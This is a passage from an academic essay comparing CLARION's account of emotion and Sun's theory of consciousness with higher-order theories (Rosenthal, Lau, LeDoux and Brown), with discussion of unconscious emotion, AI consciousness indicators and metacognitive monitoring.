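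Lambert's participants rated their anxiety after the task, but the simulated agents produce no ratings to compare with theirs. Wilson and colleagues cite the human averages as a sign that the audience had its intended effect, and they treat anxiety as the bodily consequence of a strong avoidance drive. But they give no rule for converting a drive of 0.72 into an anxiety rating.

Reported anxiety influences the design of the model as a cause rather than a result. Lambert divided his participants by how anxious they said they had been during the task. The model replaces this with a lasting predisposition to anxiety, which the tutorial calls trait anxiety, and uses it to calculate the drive. The two often go together, but they are different. For example, a generally calm woman who had a bad morning and felt very anxious during the task would count as anxious on Lambert's measure, but the model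 would give her a low predisposition and a weak drive.

Suppose two people both have a drive of 0.72. One feels her heart pounding and thinks only about the coming discussion, while the other notices nothing unusual. The simulation gives both a control of 0.53 and the same expected mistakes. This may be correct, because unnoticed anxiety could impair control just as much as felt anxiety. But then we can't tell from the fit to the error rates which of the two the agent resembles.

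Research on pressure has the same gap. *Is Pressure Stressful?*, by McCoy, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), notes that few studies had directly tested whether people find laboratory pressure stressful. Without such a test, a drop in someone's score shows that pressure changed their performance, but not how they felt about it.

To separate felt from unfelt affect, a simulation needs an experiment in which people's behaviour doesn't match their reports of how they feel. Winkielman's experiments with masked faces are a good candidate, because the faces changed how much people drank without a matching change in how they said they felt. A CLARION model would have to let the faces alter affect, and affect alter drinking, without changing the agent's rating of its own mood. The modeller would then have to specify what, besides strength, a change in affect needs before the agent can report it.

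## CLARION's own account of consciousness

Sun set out a theory of consciousness in *Learning, action, and consciousness* (1997), well before his group's work on emotion. He developed it in *Accounting for the computational basis of consciousness* (1999) and *Computation, reduction, and teleology of consciousness* (2001). On this theory, conscious and unconscious processes represent information in different formats. Unlike higher-order theories, it doesn't require the mind to represent a state for that state to be conscious, so a person's fear could be conscious on one theory and not on the other.

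### Symbols and patterns

In the 1997 paper, Sun approaches consciousness through learning. He compares experiments on implicit learning, in which people improve at a task without being able to say what they have learned, with experiments on explicit learning, in which they can say it. He uses the two kinds of learning, and the knowledge each produces, to separate the unconscious from the conscious, and models them with CLARION's two levels.

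In 1999, he explained the difference in terms of localist and distributed representation. In a localist representation, a single node stands for a single concept, as a chunk does at CLARION's top level. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activation across many nodes, and each node helps represent many other concepts. Suppose the climber's bottom-level network represents "loose rock" with activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 on three nodes, and "wet rock" with 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. No single node means "loose", so a process that depended on whether the rock was loose would have to decode the whole pattern. If she also has a chunk for "loose rock", the process only has to check whether that chunk is active.

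Sun argues that this difference in accessibility matches the difference between conscious and unconscious thought. People can usually report what they are conscious of and reason about it step by step. Chunks suit both, because rules can refer to chunks and the agent can learn words for them.

The account fits blindsight fairly well. *Modeling Consciousness* (Gök, 2009), a master's thesis that evaluates CLARION and three other models, describes people with damage to the visual cortex who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. They still answer questions about objects there more accurately than chance. In CLARION's terms, their implicit level might hold information about an object without activating the chunks needed to report seeing it.

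Format can't be the whole explanation, however. An adult has thousands of chunks but is conscious of very few at any moment, so a chunk presumably has to be active as well. In 2025, Sun described explicit processes as "relatively accessible to consciousness" and implicit ones as less so, which leaves room for this requirement because it is a weaker claim than calling them conscious and unconscious.

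Drive strengths are also awkward for the theory. The climber's danger drive is at the implicit level, yet its strength is one number that stands for one drive, which looks localist. Sun could reply that individual drives are only approximate descriptions of a more complicated state, or that the number isn't a chunk, so no explicit rule can refer to it. The second reply seems better, but it makes accessibility depend on what a representation connects to as well as on its format.

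### What consciousness is for

In the 1999 paper, Sun also proposes that the function of consciousness lies in the "synergy between the conscious and the unconscious", meaning that the two kinds of process achieve more together than either could alone.

Suppose half of a climber's moves are familiar and half are not. Her habits are very good on familiar moves, while her explicit rules are about equally good on both. With made-up success rates, the result depends on how she combines them:

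| | Familiar moves | Unfamiliar moves | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Habits only** | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| **Rules only** | 70% | 75% | 72.5% |
| **Either, chosen by coin toss** | 82.5% | 57.5% | 70% |
| **The better one for each move** | 95% | 75% | 85% |

Choosing between the two levels by coin toss does worse than using the rules alone, so having two levels doesn't help by itself. The benefit comes from using each level where it is strong. To get the full benefit, CLARION's simplest scheme, which sets the odds of choosing each level by its past performance, would need to track that performance separately for different kinds of situation.

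The levels can also help each other. Sun describes the model of creative problem solving he developed with Sébastien Hélie as a kind of inner dialogue. Explicit processes gather and analyse information, implicit processes work on the problem until an idea emerges, and explicit processes then check the idea. If it fails, they send it back and the cycle repeats. Sun also mentions Benjamin Libet's suggestion that the explicit mind can veto an action that began implicitly. For example, the climber might start reaching for a hold, then remember that it is loose and stop.

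There is some evidence that explicit knowledge has both advantages and drawbacks. Mathews and Sun taught people an artificial grammar, a set of invented rules for ordering letters, and measured how quickly and accurately they could produce sequences. The training encouraged them to form a conscious model of the rules, memorise examples, or do both. Training on the model led to accurate but slow responses. This supports a division of labour between two kinds of knowledge, although it doesn't show that the conscious kind is useful *because* it is conscious.

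### What a theory of consciousness should deliver

In *Criteria for an effective theory of consciousness and some preliminary attempts* (2004), Andrew Coward and Sun base their standard for a theory of consciousness on the physical sciences, where a rigorous theory describes the same thing at several levels of detail. Scientists can derive the causal relationships at a higher level from those at a lower level, which has fewer and simpler kinds of entity. For example, the motion of gas molecules explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Coward and Sun compare this hierarchy to the way engineers divide an electronic system into modules so they can change one function without disrupting the others.

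Coward and Sun apply the standard to two kinds of consciousness. One is access consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block defined as "availability for use in reasoning and rationally guiding speech and action" (quoted in *A Role for Qualia*). The other is phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience is like for the person having it. Coward and Sun spell out the causal relationships that each definition implies, describe the corresponding relationships in perception, memory and skill learning, and discuss how to extend them to physiology and neurons.

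CLARION's account of emotion meets only part of this demanding standard. For example, a frightened person avoids what frightens her and can often say that she is afraid. CLARION can derive the avoidance from drives and goals, and the report from an emotion label. But it doesn't identify which lower-level event, if any, makes her fear start to feel like something.

Sun's 2001 paper also criticises how existing computational models explain consciousness, and argues for an explanation based on the difference between localist and distributed representation. *Computational models of consciousness* (2007), which Sun wrote with Stan Franklin, distinguishes one-system from two-system views. On a one-system view, the same system might produce both conscious and unconscious states, with a state becoming conscious when it is strong or stable enough. CLARION, with its two levels, is a two-system model.

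Gök cautions that the reviews by Coward and Sun and by Sun and Franklin favour the reviewers' own models. Franklin developed IDA, which Gök's thesis also covers. This bias is a reason not to treat the reviews as neutral rankings, though their criticisms may still be right.

Higher-order theories don't fit neatly into the division between one system and two. A higher-order representation must represent another state, but it could be in the same network as that state or in a separate one. None of the titles on Sun's *List of Publications on Consciousness*, which runs to 2007, mentions these theories, and Sun's case for metacognition doesn't depend on them. In their paper on modelling metacognition, Sun, Zhang and Mathews argue that an architecture needs metacognition because human thinking may not work properly without it. This argument is about control and would still hold if metacognition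 contributed nothing to consciousness.

### The loose rock and the fear

Suppose the climber has an active chunk for "loose rock" but no chunk about her fear. Her danger drive is strong and her reactive affect is very negative, but all her explicit thinking is about the rock.

On Sun's theory, the climber is conscious of the loose rock because she represents it explicitly. Her fear is unconscious, or at least much less accessible. On a higher-order theory, her perception of the rock is conscious only if she also represents herself as seeing it. If she doesn't, the perception is unconscious, even though the chunk representing the rock is active and she can use it to choose her next hold.

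The theories can also disagree in the opposite direction. A network in her MCS might represent her as afraid, in a distributed form that she can't put into words. For many higher-order theorists, this could make her fear conscious, because the higher-order representation doesn't have to be conscious itself. On Sun's theory it would not, because neither the fear nor the representation of it is explicit.

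| What the climber has | Sun's theory | Higher-order theory |
|---|---|---|
| A chunk about the rock, but no representation of seeing it | conscious of the rock | not conscious of the rock |
| An implicit representation of herself as afraid | fear not conscious | fear conscious |
| An explicit representation of herself as afraid | fear conscious | fear conscious |
| A strong danger drive and nothing else | fear not conscious | fear not conscious |

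The table simplifies both theories, since Sun allows degrees of accessibility and higher-order theorists disagree about what kind of representation is necessary. Still, it shows why finding explicit processing in CLARION isn't the same as finding the representation that higher-order theorists require. It also shows that the theories are compatible in practice when an agent explicitly represents her own emotion, so it would be hard to distinguish them by studying people who can name their feelings.

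### Where emotional experience happens

Sun's theory of consciousness is hard to reconcile with his group's theory of emotion. Sun, Wilson and Lynch say that emotional processing happens mainly at the implicit level and that explicit processes are "not the main locus of the experience of emotion". But explicit processes are the ones accessible to consciousness, so it seems to follow that people experience their emotions mainly in the less conscious part of the mind.

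The contradiction disappears if "experience" just means undergoing an emotion. A person can experience a fall in blood pressure without feeling anything, and the climber might experience fear in the same sense. The paper's phrase "unconscious experiences of emotion" supports this interpretation. But then we can't use the claim about the main locus of emotional experience to determine whether her fear feels like anything or, if it does, where that feeling occurs.

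Perhaps an emotion arises mostly at the implicit level, and the person becomes conscious of it only through an explicit representation. This fits the claim that consciously recognised emotion results from deliberative appraisal, and it requires no change to the 1999 theory. However, it leaves conscious emotion with little detail. If only the chunk "fear" is conscious, the climber's terror on the wall should feel much like her unease on the ledge whenever both get the same label. The chunk could activate its microfeatures at the bottom level and so add detail, but if that made the microfeatures conscious, it would be because of their link to a chunk, not their own format.

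The result of an implicit process may be conscious even if its workings are not. Sun describes the implicit mind as not directly accessible "in terms of its inner working" and says that it may generate thoughts without identifiable intermediate steps. Feelings could arrive in the same way. The climber would feel afraid without knowing how her network combined the drop, her sensitivity to danger and her lack of good holds. This reading best explains the statement that appraisal labels a "felt affect". But the affect is itself at the implicit level, and the emotion paper does not say that it needs a chunk before the agent can feel it. If she can feel it without one, consciousness does not require explicit format.

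Sun describes accessibility as relative, which suggests a compromise in which implicit states can be slightly conscious and very strong ones more so. A person might then notice terror but not mild unease. To test this, a modeller would need a rule for how format and intensity combine, and Sun, Wilson and Lynch don't give one.

One could also put access consciousness at the explicit level and phenomenal consciousness at the implicit level. The climber's fear would then feel like something before she could reason about it or report it. This would fit the emotion paper, but it is hard to reconcile with Sun's claim in 2001 that his account "reduces the phenomenological difference to a mechanistic difference". If that difference includes how experiences feel, he can't leave feeling at the implicit level and use the explicit level to explain consciousness.

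Sun, Wilson and Lynch don't say which of these they intend. Sun's earlier theory needs the fewest changes if emotion arises at the implicit level and becomes conscious at the explicit level. But the wording of the emotion paper fits better with the view that an agent can feel an affect before identifying it.

### Is explicit format enough?

The most obvious objection is that accessibility isn't feeling. An active chunk for "loose rock" can explain why the climber warns her partner and avoids the hold, but it doesn't explain why seeing the rock feels like anything to her. Synergy doesn't explain this either, because in the example with made-up success rates, any system that used the better level for each move would succeed 85% of the time, whether or not it felt anything.

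Blindsight illustrates the objection. Suppose a patient correctly guesses that the shape in the blind area is a circle. To say so, the patient presumably activates an explicit chunk representing a circle, but still reports no experience of seeing one. Sun could answer that the chunk represents the guess and not a visual experience. That seems right, but he would then need to explain why one chunk is part of an experience while another, with much the same content, is only part of a guess.

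Sun's general reply is the reduction he proposed in 2001. If the difference between conscious and unconscious processing is a difference in representation, there is nothing further to explain, just as there is nothing further to explain about heat once we have described the motion of the molecules. But this assumes that a mechanism can explain everything about consciousness. *Computational models of consciousness* acknowledges that work in the field generally assumes that mechanistic explanations are both sufficient and necessary. That is reasonable for someone building models, but it won't persuade a reader who objects that mechanisms leave out feeling. Higher-order theorists have a similar problem, since one can also ask why representing a fear should make it feel like something.

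Another objection is that ordinary computer programs are full of explicit symbols. If localist format were enough for consciousness, a shop's stock program with a cell labelled "apples" that other parts of the program can read would be conscious of apples, which few people would accept.

Sun could answer with an argument from *Symbol grounding* (2000), which he lists among his publications on consciousness. The paper argues that symbols need a basis in subsymbolic activity and in the agent's interaction with the world. In CLARION, the chunk for "apple" links to features the agent perceives, and the agent forms its concepts in relation to its goals and actions. The stock list has none of this. This answer excludes the stock list, but it adds conditions to the theory, and a delivery robot with a camera, a neural network and a symbolic route planner might meet them all. Anyone who doubts that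 the robot feels anything will think the theory is still incomplete.

It isn't even clear that explicit symbols are the right format for conscious representations. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie distinguish vehicle theories, which explain consciousness by the kind of representations the brain uses, from process theories, which explain it by what the brain does with them. Sun's account looks like a vehicle theory, at least in its emphasis on format. O'Brien and Opie also defend a vehicle theory in *A Connectionist Theory of Phenomenal Experience* (1999), but they identify experience with patterns of activation in neural networks, the distributed format that Sun assigns to the unconscious. They had already argued in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness* (1997) that a neural network theory of the mind can support a vehicle theory of consciousness but a symbolic one can't.

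If O'Brien and Opie are right, the climber's fear could be conscious as a pattern of activation at the bottom level, without a chunk or any representation of herself as afraid. That would fit Sun, Wilson and Lynch's claim that emotional experience is mainly at the bottom level, but it would mean giving up Sun's own explanation of consciousness.

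## What higher-order theories require of a conscious emotion

Higher-order theorists hold that the climber's fear is conscious only if she is aware of it, so a pattern of activation could not make it conscious by itself. They disagree about what that awareness consists of.

### Thoughts, inner senses and dispositions

The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks that it consists of a thought. Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, quotes his definition: a conscious state is one that comes with a "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric thought" that one is in that state. Each adjective rules something out:

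- **Assertoric** means that the thought makes a claim. If the climber only wonders whether she is afraid, or imagines being afraid, that isn't enough.
- **Nondispositional** means that she is having the thought now. Being ready to have it doesn't count.
- **Noninferential** means that she hasn't consciously worked it out. Some unconscious process may still have led to the thought, as long as her awareness of the fear seems immediate to her.

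A higher-order thought is usually unconscious, so a person can't decide whether Rosenthal is right by looking inward. In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Rosenthal (2026) compares such thoughts to the unobserved entities that scientists posit, which we accept or reject according to what they explain.

David Armstrong and William Lycan developed inner-sense theories, on which the awareness is more like a perception. Carruthers and Gennaro explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on this view, our eyes and ears scan the world and an inner sense scans the resulting experiences. Its output is as fine-grained as the experiences, so the climber could be aware of a precise shade of dread she has no concept for. This also explains how people learn to recognise their own experiences. But Rosenthal objects that we have no sense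 organ for our own mental states, so inner perception is little more than a metaphor.

Peter Carruthers proposed that a state is conscious if its subject is *disposed* to have a higher-order thought about it. The climber could then be conscious of her fear, the cold and the weight of the rope without forming a separate thought about each, provided that each was disposed to cause one. Rosenthal replies that it isn't obvious how merely being disposed to think about a state could make anyone aware of it. The objection seems fair if awareness has to be happening now, since someone can be disposed to have a thought without having it.

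Uriah Kriegel places the awareness of a conscious state inside the state itself, so a conscious fear would partly represent itself. Rosenthal doubts that this changes much, because the fear would still have two distinct parts, one about the other.

### Telling a signal from noise

Activity in the visual system can come from an object in view, but also from imagination, memory, expectation or random noise. In his theory of perceptual reality monitoring, Hakwan Lau proposes that the brain has an automatic mechanism for telling these apart, and that a perception is conscious when the mechanism classifies it as reliable. According to the host of the podcast Brain Inspired, Lau compares this to a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces, say, pictures and the other judges whether they could pass as real.

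The mechanism's output must also influence what the person believes and does. Lau and his colleagues think this explains why conscious perceptions are so hard to dismiss. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them.

Lau's theory is about perception, so extending it to emotion would require deciding what counts as noise. The mechanism might have to distinguish a racing heart caused by the drop from one caused by the steep walk to the foot of the cliff.

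In 2006, Lau and Richard Passingham published an experiment that higher-order theorists often cite. They briefly showed people shapes, each followed by a mask, and found two masking conditions in which people identified the shapes equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen the shape rather than guessed. If performance can stay the same while awareness changes, awareness seems to depend on something besides how well the brain processes the shape. But the experiment relies on people's reports, and a change in how willing they were to say "seen" could produce a similar result.

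The four versions would give different tests for the climber:

| Version | What would make her fear conscious |
|---|---|
| **Higher-order thought** (Rosenthal) | She is now having the thought that she is afraid |
| **Inner sense** (Armstrong, Lycan's earlier view) | An inner sense is scanning the fear |
| **Dispositional** (Carruthers) | The fear is ready to cause a thought about itself |
| **Reality monitoring** (Lau, extended to emotion) | A mechanism has classified the fear signal as reliable, and she is inclined to believe it |

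Lau and Rosenthal also disagree about metacognition. Lau's mechanism is metacognitive, since it assesses the reliability of other processes in the brain. Rosenthal holds that higher-order awareness is "plainly different from metacognition", since a person can be aware of a thought without being able to judge how good it is, and can also monitor thoughts she is unaware of. For example, someone who gives up on a crossword clue may think of the answer an hour later. She must have kept working on it unconsciously, and something must have checked the steps for relevance. If Rosenthal is right, showing that a system monitors its own states does not establish whether it is aware of them.

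### How fear arises, according to LeDoux and Brown

Unlike these theories, the one LeDoux and Brown (2017) present in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* was designed for emotion. Richard Brown is a philosopher, and Joseph LeDoux is a neuroscientist known for his work on the amygdala, a brain structure that helps people and animals respond to threats.

LeDoux and Brown define fear as the conscious feeling a person has when in danger. They attribute that feeling to a general network of cognition in the prefrontal, parietal and insular areas of the cortex, which they think produces every other kind of conscious experience too. On their view, fear differs from seeing a pencil because the network receives different inputs. They call the circuit centred on the amygdala a *defensive survival circuit*. It detects threats and triggers reactions such as freezing and a racing heart,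 but they don't consider its activity to be fear. Many researchers call it a fear circuit and hold that it produces both the feeling of fear and the bodily reactions.

Their main example is a person who finds a snake at her feet:

1. Her visual cortex represents the snake. In parallel, her survival circuit starts the defensive reactions.
2. Her brain combines the visual information with stored facts about snakes. The result is a higher-order representation in working memory, but it is not yet conscious.
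3. A further representation, directed at the first, makes her conscious that there is a dangerous snake here. LeDoux and Brown call this *noetic* consciousness, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for awareness of facts.
4. If the nonconscious representation includes information about herself, she is conscious of the danger as something happening to *her*. Tulving's term for this is *autonoetic* consciousness.
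5. If it also includes what she knows about fear, usually along with the effects of the survival circuit, she feels afraid.

The third step departs from Rosenthal's theory, in which one higher-order thought makes a perception conscious. LeDoux and Brown require a representation of a higher-order representation, and they don't require an underlying sensory state. They changed this partly because of a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations. If these people have little or no first-order visual representation, something else must account for what they experience.

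The survival circuit releases chemicals that raise arousal across the brain, directs attention towards the threat, and changes the body, which then sends signals back to the brain. These effects intensify feelings of fear and help sustain them. LeDoux and Brown therefore predict that damage to the circuit would weaken these feelings without abolishing them. Existential dread, which may not involve a survival circuit, would still count as fear.

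A person's *fear schema* is what she knows about fear, including facts about harmful things, typical reactions to them and memories of how she has coped before. Part of the schema can activate the rest, so noticing that she has frozen and that her heart is racing may be enough to bring the whole schema to mind. Children learn such schemas gradually, and with experience they learn to tell fright from panic or dread.

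This comes close to inferring fear from symptoms, which Rosenthal's definition excludes. The two accounts are compatible if the person fills in the schema unconsciously and the fear seems immediate. They would be harder to reconcile if the person consciously reasoned that a racing heart must mean fear.

### Why they think emotion needs a self

LeDoux and Brown summarise their position as "no self, no emotion." They argue that an event produces an emotion in you only if it affects you. A friend's suffering produces one because the friend is in a sense part of you, but a stranger's does so only if you put yourself in the stranger's place.

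In Rosenthal's theory, the thought "*I* am afraid" already refers to the self, but this "I" only marks the state as one's own. LeDoux and Brown require a fuller self, a body of memories about who you are, what has happened to you and how you tend to act and feel. Including this self isn't enough for emotion, because you can be aware that it is you looking at a pencil and feel nothing much about it.

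LeDoux and Brown's argument shows that an emotion has to concern something that matters to the person. It is less clear that she has to represent herself for it to matter. A cat matters to a mouse whether or not the mouse has any memories about who it is. LeDoux and Brown accept the consequence that an animal without self-awareness might be conscious of danger but would have no emotions. Readers who find this implausible have a reason to doubt that emotions require self-representation.

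A 2017 commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* argues that LeDoux and Brown "go too far". It cites decades of work by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp on similarities between the emotional circuits of different mammals. On this view, emotion may need some implicit sense of self, but its tone is set before the cognitive networks appraise anything.

LeDoux has kept the requirement in later work. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* (2024) summarises his 2021 proposal, which adds a third, *anoetic* kind of consciousness that depends on procedural memory, which underlies skills and habits. The proposal still treats all emotional states as autonoetic. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), LeDoux argues that danger is universal but fear is not, and defines fear as a personal experience shaped by schemas, narrative and culture. The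 review *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* (2023) groups his theory with others that deny that subcortical circuits alone can produce an emotional experience. Other theories therefore share his view that the cortex must contribute, but his requirement of an autobiographical self is a stronger claim that a reader can reject separately.

Identifying emotion with the conscious experience also implies that emotions can never be unconscious and that people can't be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling. A man who has been slamming cupboard doors might realise at nine o'clock that he has been angry with his manager since lunch. Rosenthal can accept that he was angry all afternoon, but for LeDoux and Brown he wasn't angry until nine. On their view, something nonconscious made him slam the doors, and his wife would have been wrong to tell him at six that he felt angry.

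### Is there evidence of unconscious emotion?

*The Three-Process Model of Implicit and Explicit Emotion* (Smith, 2020) distinguishes three findings that researchers have described as unconscious emotion, only one of which involves an emotion that the person doesn't feel.

In the first case, people consciously feel a change but don't know what caused it. When experimenters flash an emotional picture too briefly for participants to see, the participants react physically and report a change in how they feel.

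In the second, behaviour changes but reported feeling does not. Examples include Winkielman and Berridge's 2004 paper and the later experiments on masked faces, which compare the effects of subliminal smiles and frowns. People's behaviour shifts in the direction of the expression, but they report no change in mood. In 2007, Yael Zemack-Rugar and her colleagues tested more specific emotions by flashing adjectives related to guilt or sadness. The guilt words made people more helpful and less self-indulgent, as guilt would, while the sadness words didn't, and neither set changed how people said they felt.

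The third finding is that emotional associations can be learned unconsciously. A person may feel uncomfortable whenever she enters a certain room without knowing how she came to associate it with something bad. Animals have even acquired conditioned fear under general anaesthesia.

The second finding matters most for higher-order theories because it suggests that an affective state can influence behaviour without the person being aware of it. Smith warns that few such studies exist. The faces may have affected behaviour without producing any emotion, or they may have produced a feeling too slight or brief to show up in a mood rating.

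LeDoux and Brown add evidence about threats. Threatening pictures that people deny seeing still activate the amygdala and cause bodily reactions, yet people report no fear, even when told to examine their experience carefully. Feelings of fear also correlate poorly with behaviour and physiology. Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threats but doesn't remove the experience of fear.

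Their evidence from blindsight is less secure. They say that people with blindsight react physiologically to threats in the blind area without reporting fear, while Smith says that such patients do report emotional effects. Both cite the same 2010 review by Marco Tamietto and Beatrice de Gelder. Both claims could be true if patients feel vaguely uneasy but not afraid. In that case, however, an unseen threat can change what a person feels.

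First-order theorists can accept most of these results. Panksepp held that subcortical circuits produce basic feelings that "lack reflective awareness" but still feel a specific way. Antonio Damasio has proposed that basic feelings arise when the brain represents the state of the body, and he now places that representation in subcortical areas too. On either view, a person who reports no change in mood may still have felt something without being able to reflect on it. It is also not a serious problem for these views that people can still feel fear after amygdala damage, because other subcortical areas could be responsible.

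LeDoux and Brown reply that it is hard to imagine having an experience one isn't aware of, and that claims about such experiences are difficult to verify or falsify scientifically. This is a difficulty for the first-order view, but relying on reports favours their side because it can only detect feelings that people can report. The evidence supports a separation between reactions to threat and *reported* fear, but whether unreported reactions feel like anything is still in dispute.

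### The four higher-order indicators

In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues turned several scientific theories of consciousness into a checklist for artificial systems. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts, they derived 14 indicators, properties that would make a system more likely to be conscious. Four come from higher-order theories, mostly Lau's:

- **Perception with more than one source.** The system's perceptual modules can generate content from the top down, as in imagination, or are subject to noise. Without this, there would be nothing for a monitor to sort.
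- **Metacognitive monitoring.** The system distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.
- **Agency guided by beliefs.** A general system forms beliefs and selects actions, and it has a strong tendency to update its beliefs according to what the monitoring finds.
- **A quality space.** The system represents qualities on continuous scales, using relatively few active units for each. The red of a tulip is then close to the red of an apple and far from the green of a leaf. On this account, such similarities are what give experiences their particular character.

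The fourth is fairly easy to satisfy, because all deep neural networks represent things on continuous scales, but the second and third are more demanding. None of the four mentions emotion, and none requires a system to represent itself as being in a state, so a system could meet all four and still lack the thought "I am afraid". *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that Campero's 2024 list of indicators for valenced experience (experience that feels good or bad) fills part of this gap.

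Butlin, Long and colleagues restated their method more formally in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. The 2023 checklist was based on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. In 2025 they argued that the method can also accommodate theories that reject this view.

### False and empty higher-order states

If awareness of a state is separate from the state, it can misrepresent the state or occur without it. Suppose the climber is excited, but her higher-order thought is "I am afraid". Does she feel excitement or fear? And if she has that thought without being in any state like fear or excitement, does she feel anything? Ned Block and Joseph Levine regard these cases as a serious problem for higher-order theories.

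Rosenthal replies that a theorist could stipulate that such mismatches never happen, but he doesn't think this is necessary. For him, consciousness is how our mental lives appear to us, and appearances can be wrong. He cites change blindness, in which people fail to notice a large change in an object they are looking at. It seems to them that they still see the old version, although there is evidence that their visual system has registered the new one. He treats an empty higher-order thought as an extreme case of the same error. On his view, the excited climber therefore feels fear, and so does the climber who has no underlying emotion.

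The reply is consistent, but it leaves a problem for the theory, which was meant to explain what makes a mental state conscious. In the empty case, there is only the higher-order thought, which is itself unconscious, and no other state for it to make conscious. LeDoux and Brown partly avoid this problem by identifying the experience with the higher-order state, so no underlying state has to become conscious. The survival circuit then becomes optional for fear, which will bother anyone who thinks that fear without any alarm is only a belief about danger.

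### Tiny networks

Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued in 2007 that a very small network could meet the conditions for consciousness in many theories. A crude version for higher-order theories needs only two units. Unit A activates when there is a threat, and unit B activates when A does. B carries information about A, so if carrying information about something is enough to represent it, B is a higher-order representation, but hardly anyone would conclude that the two units feel fear.

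A higher-order theorist can answer that B doesn't represent A *as a state of the system*. Since a threat normally activates both units, B could equally represent the threat. B also isn't an assertion, because the network has no beliefs for B to change. For the same reason, the network doesn't meet Lau's requirement of a general system for belief and action.

This is a good answer if the theorist has a reason for the extra conditions besides wanting to exclude small networks. The conditions on assertion and belief are justified in this way, because they explain why conscious experience seems to show us how things are. But a critic can always build a slightly larger network that satisfies them, and eventually the theorist must either accept that a fairly simple machine is conscious or say what it still lacks.

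### Is any computation enough?

Some philosophers and scientists hold biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living things. On this view, a program could have every representation that higher-order theories require and still feel nothing. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes the opposing view, computational functionalism, as mainstream in philosophy of mind but not a consensus, and notes that the 2023 checklist includes no argument for it.

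*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) takes a position between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. It argues that machines that reproduce human abilities, arguably without being conscious, have weakened the case for computational functionalism. But it treats biological naturalism mainly as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness, which leaves room for combining the two views.

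A higher-order theory could correctly describe what separates people's conscious emotions from their unconscious ones even if a computer with the same organisation felt nothing. If so, finding that organisation in a cognitive architecture would support the architecture as a model of conscious emotion without settling whether the program itself feels anything.

### Requirements to check against an architecture

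Higher-order theories have no single shared test for a conscious emotion, but five requirements cover most of their conditions. The first four follow Rosenthal most closely, and the fifth comes mainly from Lau. Carruthers would relax these requirements by accepting a representation that the agent is only disposed to form.

1. **Content about the agent's own state.** The representation is about the fear, and not only about the drop or the danger.
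2. **Attribution to itself.** It represents the fear as the agent's own. A thin "I" is enough for Rosenthal, while LeDoux and Brown also require stored knowledge about the self.
3. **Assertion.** It commits the agent to being afraid, as wondering or imagining would not.
4. **Apparent immediacy.** The agent doesn't arrive at it by conscious inference from evidence such as shaking hands.
5. **Effect on belief and report.** It can change what the agent believes about itself, what it does and what it says.

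## Whether monitoring a drive amounts to representing it as a mental state

The climber's metacognitive subsystem (MCS) receives a danger drive of 0.82 and acts on it. On a higher-order theory, her fear is conscious only if something in her also represents it as a state she is in. Nobody appears to have published an assessment of whether the MCS, or its counterpart in similar architectures, does this. Nolte and colleagues come fairly close. They review how 36 metacognitive architectures store and reuse records of their own processing, but they deliberately set aside whether such records involve experience. Answering the question for CLARION therefore requires applying general accounts of metacognition to what Sun's group has described.

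### Using a signal without representing it

In the goal module, 0.82 is a weight that sets how much safety counts. The module needs information about how serious the danger is for her, but it doesn't need to represent that she has a drive of that strength.

Taking a state as input can't be the same as representing oneself as being in it. In a ten-layer network that recognises pictures, each layer after the first takes the previous layer's activation as input. If taking a state as input were enough to represent it as one's own, the second layer would contain higher-order representations, the third would contain representations of those, and so on. It is more natural to think that the later layers represent more complicated features of the picture, such as an ear or a face.

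Acting on another controller isn't enough either. Suppose every room in an office has a thermostat that calls for heat when the temperature falls below 20 degrees. A master thermostat in the basement counts the calls and lowers every room's setting to 18 when the boiler can't keep up. It gets information from other controllers and changes how they respond, much as the MCS does when it lowers a gain. We can explain everything it does by treating the calls as information about cold rooms, without adding that it represents the thermostats as wanting heat.

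One way to tell the difference is by the mistakes that are possible. A representation *of the drive* should be able to be wrong about the drive, just as the danger drive can be wrong about danger, for example if the climber hasn't noticed a broad ledge just below her. The goal module has no second item that could fail to match the drive, because the number it uses is the drive's own output. If noise on the way turned 0.82 into 0.4, one could say that the module had the wrong value for her fear, but one could equally say that it had the wrong value for the danger, and nothing the module does favours the first description.

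Psychologists who study animals take similar precautions. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, lists Robert Hampton's criteria for metacognition in animals. The animal must regulate a behaviour that researchers can score for accuracy, and its response must not depend on a learned association with something in the environment. A monkey that skips the memory tests it would have failed may meet these criteria, but one that backs away from a cliff doesn't, because the cliff is enough to explain its retreat. By the same standard, the climber's retreat is not evidence of metacognition, even though the metacognitive subsystem selected it.

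### Error signals that are about other representations

The case for the MCS starts from a less demanding view of what it takes to represent a representation. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012) argues that a fairly simple learning signal does this, though he notes that people often regard it as a particularly sophisticated achievement.

The signal is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found such a signal in the dopamine neurons of monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a light or sound. The neurons fired more than usual after the cue, but not after the juice it predicted. They also fired more when juice arrived without a cue. When no juice followed the cue, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment the juice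 was due.

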